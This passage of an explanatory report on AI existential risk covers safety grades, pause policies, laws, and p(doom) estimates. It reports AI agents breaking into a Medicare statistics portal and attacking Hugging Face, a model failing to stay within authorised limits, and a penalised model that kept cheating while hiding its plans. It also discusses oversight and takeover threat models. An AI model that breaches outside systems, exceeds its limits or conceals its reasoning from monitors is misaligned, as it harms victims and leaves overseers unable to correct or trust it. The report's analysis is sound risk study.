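| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and its monitoring of the models it uses internally. The panel also found problems with who makes decisions, since OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group and it is unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

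The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the boundary. The institute is also not a neutral judge, since it campaigns against superintelligence and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement. Two of the panel's members, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have publicly warned about losing control of AI. Mistral, which did not answer the institute's survey, told AFP that the framework does not suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

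These are reasons to distrust the exact ranking, but they do less to explain why even the best company got a D+ for existential safety. The evidence ends on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether competition punishes caution

Anthropic defends its new policy mainly by arguing that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone, because more reckless rivals would then set the pace of development. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, with the careful company contributing 3 percentage points and its rivals 7. If the careful company stops and its customers and staff move to the rivals, the rivals' contribution might rise to 9 points, but the total would still fall from 10% to 9%. The pause increases the total risk only if the rivals' contribution rises above 10 points.

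Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its rivals react strongly. The company also says that falling behind would leave a company unable to do useful safety research, which would add to the drawbacks of pausing. That may be true, but Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Several companies paused or delayed some of their work in the following months. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models, and told the Associated Press that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably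 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

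One rise in a share price is weak evidence. Investors may have thought the new model must be impressive, or that a short delay would prevent an expensive accident. But together these decisions show that a leading company can stop for weeks without collapsing. They show much less about whether it could stop for a year while rivals continue, which would be a real test of Anthropic's argument.

The effect of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to general release. This protects the public from misuse of the model, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, which is where Hubinger and Christiano expect the danger to arise. OpenAI's training pauses are more relevant to that danger. Even so, OpenAI's agents did more research work per researcher in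 October than in August, so the pauses did not stop the growth of automated research for long.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also reward caution. When new recruits chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but it has some independent support. Zvi, who criticises Anthropic's new policy, credits the earlier versions with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks.

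In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar reluctance across the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

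### Twelve weeks to reach the Australian government

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In November the government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
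|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learned of it | 92 |

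Some reports give 18 June for the breach, because it was still the previous day in the United States.

Three separate failures account for the three months. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the victim, which is late disclosure in the strict sense. The last nine days were the Australian government's delay. OpenAI made a quick response harder by writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, but a warning of this kind should not take nine days to reach the people responsible for national cybersecurity.

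Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company would now notify victims immediately (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but accepted that it should have passed on what it knew.

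Other organisations have long had to work with partial information. European data protection law, for instance, generally gives them 72 hours to report a breach of personal data and lets them send further details later. OpenAI took nearly ten times as long in the Medicare case. The rule did not govern that case, in which OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal data, but it is a reasonable benchmark.

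Readers can judge this delay without having an opinion about superintelligence, because a government can't repair a weakness it hasn't heard of, whether the intruder was an AI agent or a person.

OpenAI was much faster after the attack on Hugging Face, publicly acknowledging its agents' role within two weeks of discovering it. It has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The search for further cases costs over $500,000 a day. This effort counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also shows how much the company missed at the time. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

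### What outsiders can verify

That admission makes a company's safety record harder to check. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves. The Future of Life Institute also used surveys and press reports, but says it could not independently verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

METR has had much better access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though on terms the companies had agreed to. These arrangements disprove the claim that outsiders can verify nothing, but not the weaker claim that they can verify only what a company lets them see.

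The arrangements are improving. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but have access similar to an employee's. The company's policy also calls for outside review of some of its risk reports. Anthropic does not treat either as enough. It writes in the same policy that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate, but in most countries nobody has that authority.

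### What the law covers

In 2025 California passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The law makes a voluntary promise binding, but only until the company rewrites it. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could legally drop a commitment to pause. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about two days of OpenAI's spending on its search for past incidents. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, because the definition mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic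 damage, and models that deceive their own developer in a way that adds to catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The *AI Safety Index* lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the other two as a law in force or due to take effect. Nobody can yet judge how well the New York law works, but American law now addresses catastrophic risk from AI.

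The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

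However, the act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it generally exempts research and testing before that point. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. A company that used an unreleased model to automate its own research might therefore have few duties under the act just when, in Christiano's account, the risk is greatest.

Governments can also act quickly with laws they passed for other purposes. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. NDTV, which describes the order as a ban on releasing the Mythos model to foreigners, reports that the government lifted it on 30 June. The order disproves the claim that no government can stop a release, but it does not show that the US government has a considered policy,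 since officials lifted it within three weeks.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump described it as morally binding.

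A company that ignored the accord would therefore face no penalty under the accord itself. It might still face one under consumer law, because the Federal Trade Commission has often treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. None of the reported terms limits what a company may build or requires it to stop training. Four of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* did not sign the accord: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

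It goes further than the 2023 commitments in one way, because an external auditor could check whether a company does what it promised. How much that helps depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and whether the public can read the results.

Australia has moved more slowly but may adopt firmer rules. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

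### Adequate by what standard

Dates can establish whether OpenAI disclosed a breach late, but judging whether its precautions are "inadequate" requires deciding how much safety people are entitled to, which depends on the size of the risk.

Ordinary negligence law already has a way of dealing with this. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

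B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. A company that declines to spend $1 million to remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss is careless, because the expected loss is $5 million. Telling Services Australia about the breach in August would have put almost no burden on OpenAI, so the delay fails this test even if the possible harm was modest.

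The same formula can justify very large spending to prevent extinction. American government agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million. At that price, a precaution that lowered the chance of everyone's death by one in a million would be worth about $83 billion. People who take extinction seriously can therefore call almost any current level of spending inadequate by applying the same rule a court would. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure the probability, P. If the true reduction were one in a billion, the same precaution would be worth $83 million.

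By comparison, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these two levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Christiano, who says the industry is not on track to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level", puts the chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year. If loss of control gave each person an even chance of dying, each person's risk would be 2% for the year, 200 times the British limit. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone and the risk were spread evenly over 77 years, each person's risk would be about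 1 in 64,000 a year. That is within the limit but about 16 times too high to count as broadly acceptable.

So even at the sceptics' estimate of the risk, an ordinary industrial operator would have to keep looking for affordable precautions. That estimate would not justify closing the site, but Christiano's would. People who estimate the risk differently can therefore agree on every fact about Anthropic's policy and the California law and still disagree about whether these measures are adequate.

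The two standards also differ over who has to prove what, and when. Ordinary liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred. The victim has to show that a product was defective or its maker careless, and the prospect of paying damages encourages other companies to take care. This works poorly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, and not at all if nobody survives to sue. People who fear extinction therefore tend to share Coxon's demand for proof of safety beforehand. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers already have to satisfy a regulator before selling their products, but they can run trials and test flights first.

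By the standards of a software company with a security problem, Anthropic took a substantial precaution in holding back its most valuable product for six weeks. But its head of alignment science says that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and for a company in that position the delay would be enough only if the model cannot help to build one.

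## How the claims combine into a probability

Two people can both give a p(doom) of 10% but disagree about the claims behind it. One might be certain that superintelligence is coming and think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other might think superintelligence has only a 10% chance of arriving but be certain that it would kill everyone if it did. News of a breakthrough in AI research should raise the second person's estimate but not the first's, because the first is already certain that superintelligence is coming. To know what would change an estimate, a reader has to know which claims went into it and how the person combined them.

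### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, did this in detail for his own estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

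His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability conditional on all the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
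| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

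0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises.

The first premise is a capability claim. The third and fourth are mostly about containment, and the last two are about the outcome. No premise is specifically about governance, but governance affects several of them, because companies decide whether to release risky systems and governments decide how to respond to the first serious accidents.

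Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because he thought that training against visible power-seeking might be very effective, and that tests would reveal many problems unless systems actively deceived their testers. The 2025 experiment at OpenAI, in which a penalised model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans, is a reason to raise this figure. He expected warning signs before any trillion-dollar disaster and thought people might respond well enough to prevent it. Even if they did not, a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and such a loss would be far less severe than everyone permanently losing power.

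Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

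Someone who thinks the progress of the past five years has settled the first two premises can replace both with 100%. If they keep Carlsmith's other figures, they get 9.9%, which is nearly double his original estimate and the highest that certainty about capability alone can raise it. To reach 50%, they also have to be much more pessimistic than he was about containment and its consequences.

### Objections to multiplying

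Carlsmith discusses three ways a calculation like his can go wrong. One is that the answer depends on how many steps the argument has. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so they tend to set the probability of each step a little too low, and the more steps there are, the more this lowers the final probability.

| Probability given to every step | Three steps | Four steps | Six steps |
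|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 41% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 53% |

If the right probability for each of six premises were 90%, a cautious person who assigned 80% to each would halve the combined probability, from 53% to 26%. Someone who had no idea and assigned 50% to every premise would get 1.6% or 12.5%, depending only on whether the argument had six premises or three.

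It is also hard to imagine fully what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance when considered alone, and multiplying three of these gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is:

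½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 26%

If the first step happens, alignment is more likely to be hard, so the second step should get a probability of 68% and the third 76%. Someone who doesn't make these adjustments will underestimate the risk by a factor of two. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so his method allows for this in principle, but nobody can be sure they have adjusted enough.

The third problem is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, and would add a percentage point or two. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI to seize power. The slow erosion of society described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* would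 also mostly fall outside his premises.

Steps that must all happen are conjunctive, and their probabilities multiply. Routes that each lead to the outcome alone are disjunctive, and every extra route raises the total. If three independent routes had chances of 5%, 3% and 4%, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96) = 11.5%

The probability of disaster can depend more on whether disaster or survival requires many conditions than on the probability assigned to each condition. If four independent conditions each have an 80% chance, the probability of disaster is 41% when disaster requires all four and 59% when survival does. People who share Yudkowsky's view think survival requires many conditions, because developers would have to solve alignment, apply the solution correctly the first time and stop everyone else from building something dangerous.

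Carlsmith replies that estimating the probability without separate steps can also mislead. In the online discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he told a critic that people who do not split up a claim may overlook how many things it requires. For example, someone guessing the chance that a bill becomes law may forget that it has to get past a committee, two chambers and the president. He also reworked his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He admits this is a weak check because he was already used to the six original figures.

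Another participant in the discussion objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. The estimate is the same either way, but it sounds alarming as 5% to someone who expects things to go well and complacent as 95% to someone who expects a disaster.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects from the opposite direction that an average is misleading when the premises are this uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is 5.9%, although the risk is most likely 1%. Bates's own best estimate is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. This is a good point about what kind of world we probably live in, but someone deciding how much to spend on insurance should still use the average, because the bad case accounts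 for most of the expected loss.

### Asking what would have to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive instead of how it could be destroyed. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (a cultural plateau).
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
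- Some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them (oversight).

They compare this to tossing up to four coins, where humanity survives if any of them lands heads. The coins can be biased, and the probability of destruction is the chance that all four land tails. These are their examples, with each safeguard's chance of working if the ones before it have failed:

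| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's final risk estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of each safeguard's chance of failing differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and his colleagues also consider someone who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working. They put the resulting risk at 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

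They argue that the strong optimist's view is hard to defend, because each safeguard faces a serious difficulty of its own. Companies are spending enormous sums to prevent a technical plateau. A ban needs the agreement of the whole world, although each country would gain by carrying on. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight has to work every time. They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% confident of a plateau has to give alignment and oversight together a 75% chance of working to keep the risk that low:

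0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and such a long period makes high figures easier to reach. A risk of one in 10,000 each year would add up to 26% over 3,000 years. They also count near-extinction and a complete loss of personal autonomy as destruction, though not a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free.

The philosophical reply *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the survival-story approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looking for exceptions. The approach is useful because it makes optimists say what they are relying on. But it does not establish that the starting assumption is right, and a critic could demand survival stories for any new technology.

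This approach also has the problems with multiplying. The probability of destruction is still a product, so adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to 3.1%. Alignment and oversight could also fail together if people cannot recognise bad behaviour in AI systems. Someone who gave oversight a 50% chance of working before considering this should then give it a much lower chance.

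### The estimates side by side

Most published estimates come without any such working. Some are personal guesses, and others are medians from surveys and forecasting projects.

Hubinger's figure of over 10% caused the stir in September 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees at a summit for leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

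The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed broader groups. In its 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts debated long-term risks for months. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a newer panel, surveyed in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The institute also publishes automated forecasts by AI models, which Harford summarises.

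| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% | None stated |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated; well over 10% if developers race without precautions |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% | None |
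| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% | Slow AI progress |
| The same panel | The same | 2100 | Median 10% | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Automated forecasts, 2026 | AI kills about 10% of people | 2050 | Under 5% | None reported |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Misaligned AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 2070 | Over 10% | None |
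| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% | None |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% | None |

Four rows contain the number 10%, but each is about something different. Hubinger's estimate is for everyone dying within a decade. The expert panel's 10% assumes rapid AI progress and is for a disaster at any time this century that could leave billions of survivors. Christiano's is for a takeover that need not kill anyone. Averaging these figures would not give the probability of any particular outcome.

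Some estimates can be compared because one outcome includes another. Anyone who gives extinction by 2036 more than 10% must give at least that much to extinction by 2100, and at least that much to extinction or disempowerment by 2100. Hubinger's figure is therefore compatible with the safety leaders' median of 25%. It contradicts the tournament's medians, which are much lower even though they cover a far longer period, and differences in wording don't explain that disagreement.

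Dates complicate even a single estimate. The Irish Times gave the figure of over 10% as the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over a decade, only about 4% would fall before the 2030 World Cup, which the newspaper used as its deadline. An even spread is not a reasonable assumption, though, because Hubinger worries mainly about a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

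Christiano's figure also changed when it was reported. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his statement, which compared 10% with 1%. He has separately given a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the next year. The two statements are consistent if he was thinking in ratios, because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. A headline of 4% would have been closer to his view.

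A takeover risk of 4% a year would add up to 34% over ten years if it stayed constant. That makes Christiano look far more pessimistic than Hubinger, but their estimates would roughly agree if Christiano thought that three in ten takeovers would end in extinction. So an apparent dispute about how likely disaster is may actually be about what happens after a takeover.

The median of 25% also reflects who was asked. People who think the risk is tiny seldom attend summits about it, so most of the respondents were already worried. Carlsmith gives the same warning about himself, because most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who are concerned about it. Some of the summit's respondents disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the probability of extinction alone below 10%, but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility and was not sure it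 would be bad.

The tournament had the different problem of rewarding accuracy on questions that nobody can check until 2100. Its organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting other forecasters' answers. Those who did best at this gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction, compared with 3% for the whole group. But that fifth was only five people, and predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting events. Superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought, and they are a small community who often talk to one another.

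### What conditional forecasts add

The expert panel's two medians, one for slow AI progress and one for rapid progress, come closer to separating the claims than any single p(doom) does. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert thought rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely.

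If these were the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a probability of p should estimate the total risk as:

2% × (1 − p) + 10% × p

The answer is 4% if p is 25% and 8% if p is 75%. People who share the panel's view of the consequences but disagree completely about capability can therefore differ by at most a factor of five, so any larger gap must have another source. The formula is only a guide, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

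The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. In a follow-up survey, organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Doubts about capability clearly explain part of the superforecasters' low estimate. But their estimate was still only 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive, so most of their optimism was about what AGI would do.

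Dividing Christiano's takeover estimate by his superintelligence estimate is not a reliable way to find out how dangerous he thinks superintelligence is, because the two have different stated conditions. He gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development does not slow down, but he stated no such condition for his 4% chance of takeover. The division gives 12%. If he thinks a slowdown is fairly likely, superintelligence has less than a one in three chance overall, and the danger he sees in it is greater than 12%.

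Conditional forecasts still don't isolate causes, so some of the panel's fivefold difference could come from weak regulation in the rapid scenario rather than from the technology. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a possible remedy, which is to divide possible futures by many other variables and compare cases that differ in only one. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well models do this on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Success at Freeciv would be only preliminary evidence, because researchers can't rerun real events in this way.

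Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Both are still weak at forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical challenges, during the year. Anyone who thinks forecasters keep underestimating AI in this way has a reason to move from the panel's 2% towards its 10%. This weakness is also a reason to put less trust in the automated forecast of under 5%.

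### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

Forecasters can use a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, but extinction caused by AI has no suitable one. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

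A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, partly from their understanding of how asteroids move. But nobody has a tested theory of how a superintelligence would behave or how governments would respond to it. Carlsmith's argument has the form of such a calculation, but each number he puts into it is a judgement.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if it came with a good record. Such a record is very hard to build for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so a hundred questions without a disaster would favour the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. Extinction forecasts have the further problem that nobody would survive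 to record a correct prediction of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the legitimacy of basing policy on such estimates. A government that restricts the release of openly available AI models, for example, burdens particular people and owes them a justification. Experts' guess that the risk is 10% is a weak justification, because reasonable people can reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

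The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that forecasts of doom can increase the risk, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety. She has written that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless". The predictions also vary partly because forecasters are often answering different questions. But when superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in the 2022 tournament, their medians still differed by a factor of eight.

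Harford objects that even an accurate number can leave out important information. He retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take, and so did not plan for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone who learns that the risk is exactly 10% still doesn't know whether the danger comes from a runaway AI system, a dictator with an obedient one, or a slow loss of control over the economy.

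### Why people still need estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers have no validated method behind them, but that doesn't mean people can do without them. Even a government that declines to act has made a judgement about the risk. By American agencies' usual valuation, removing a one-in-a-million chance of everyone's death is worth $83 billion. Suppose a measure would cost that much and remove a tenth of the risk. Officials who apply that valuation and reject the measure as too expensive are acting as if the risk is below 1 in 100,000. That figure has no validated method behind it either, and nobody can challenge it because it has not been stated.

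For the same reason, estimates too unreliable to justify a probability of 10% cannot justify 0.001% either, or any confident claim that the danger is negligible. The critique supports at most a wide range, which policymakers can sometimes use. A cheap precaution may be worth taking at any probability from 0.1% to 30%, while a very expensive one may be worthwhile only near the top of that range.

Words such as "serious" or "remote" do not solve the problem, because people understand them differently. Carlsmith gives numbers mainly so that others can see where they disagree with him. A critic who gives the third premise 10% instead of 40% has identified a specific dispute about alignment. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others track who has been right about AI progress.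 It presents these probabilities as a complement to scenario planning, which would also partly answer Harford's objection.

Forecasts of smaller harms make this kind of tracking possible within a few years. The expert panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the general public. If such an event happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the experts' 62% gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. One event would not settle who was right, but the institute's automated forecasts cover a range of losses, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds.

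These forecasts need exact wording to be scored fairly. The panel also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US export-control order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but the institute did not count it because the models had already been released.

Success at forecasting small harms would be only limited evidence of skill at forecasting large ones. Seismologists can estimate how often great earthquakes happen from the number of small ones, because the same process produces both. Data breaches and an AI takeover may not share a process in this way, especially if AI systems behave differently once nobody can correct them. Carlsmith's fourth premise is a more relevant test, since it concerns AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. His figures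 from 2021 imply a 13.5% chance that such systems will do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, an outcome that people would still be alive to observe.

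## Which claims each proposed response depends on

Each response to AI risk depends on its own set of claims, although people often argue as if they had to accept or reject all the responses together. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% can still want OpenAI to tell the Australian government promptly when an agent breaks into a government website. Someone who puts it at 20% may also want an international treaty.

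The table gives the weakest set of claims that would justify each of six responses. If any claim in a row is false, that response loses its justification. Every row also assumes that the response's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so a measure with greater drawbacks needs a greater danger to justify it.

| Response | Weakest claims that would justify it | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security for test environments | Agents under test sometimes attack outside systems (containment) | Any forecast; any view on extinction |
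| Mandatory incident reporting | Such attacks happen, and companies sometimes warn the victims too late (containment, governance) | Any forecast; any explanation of why agents attack |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Companies sometimes miss or misjudge dangers that only an insider could see (governance) | Superintelligence; bad faith by the companies |
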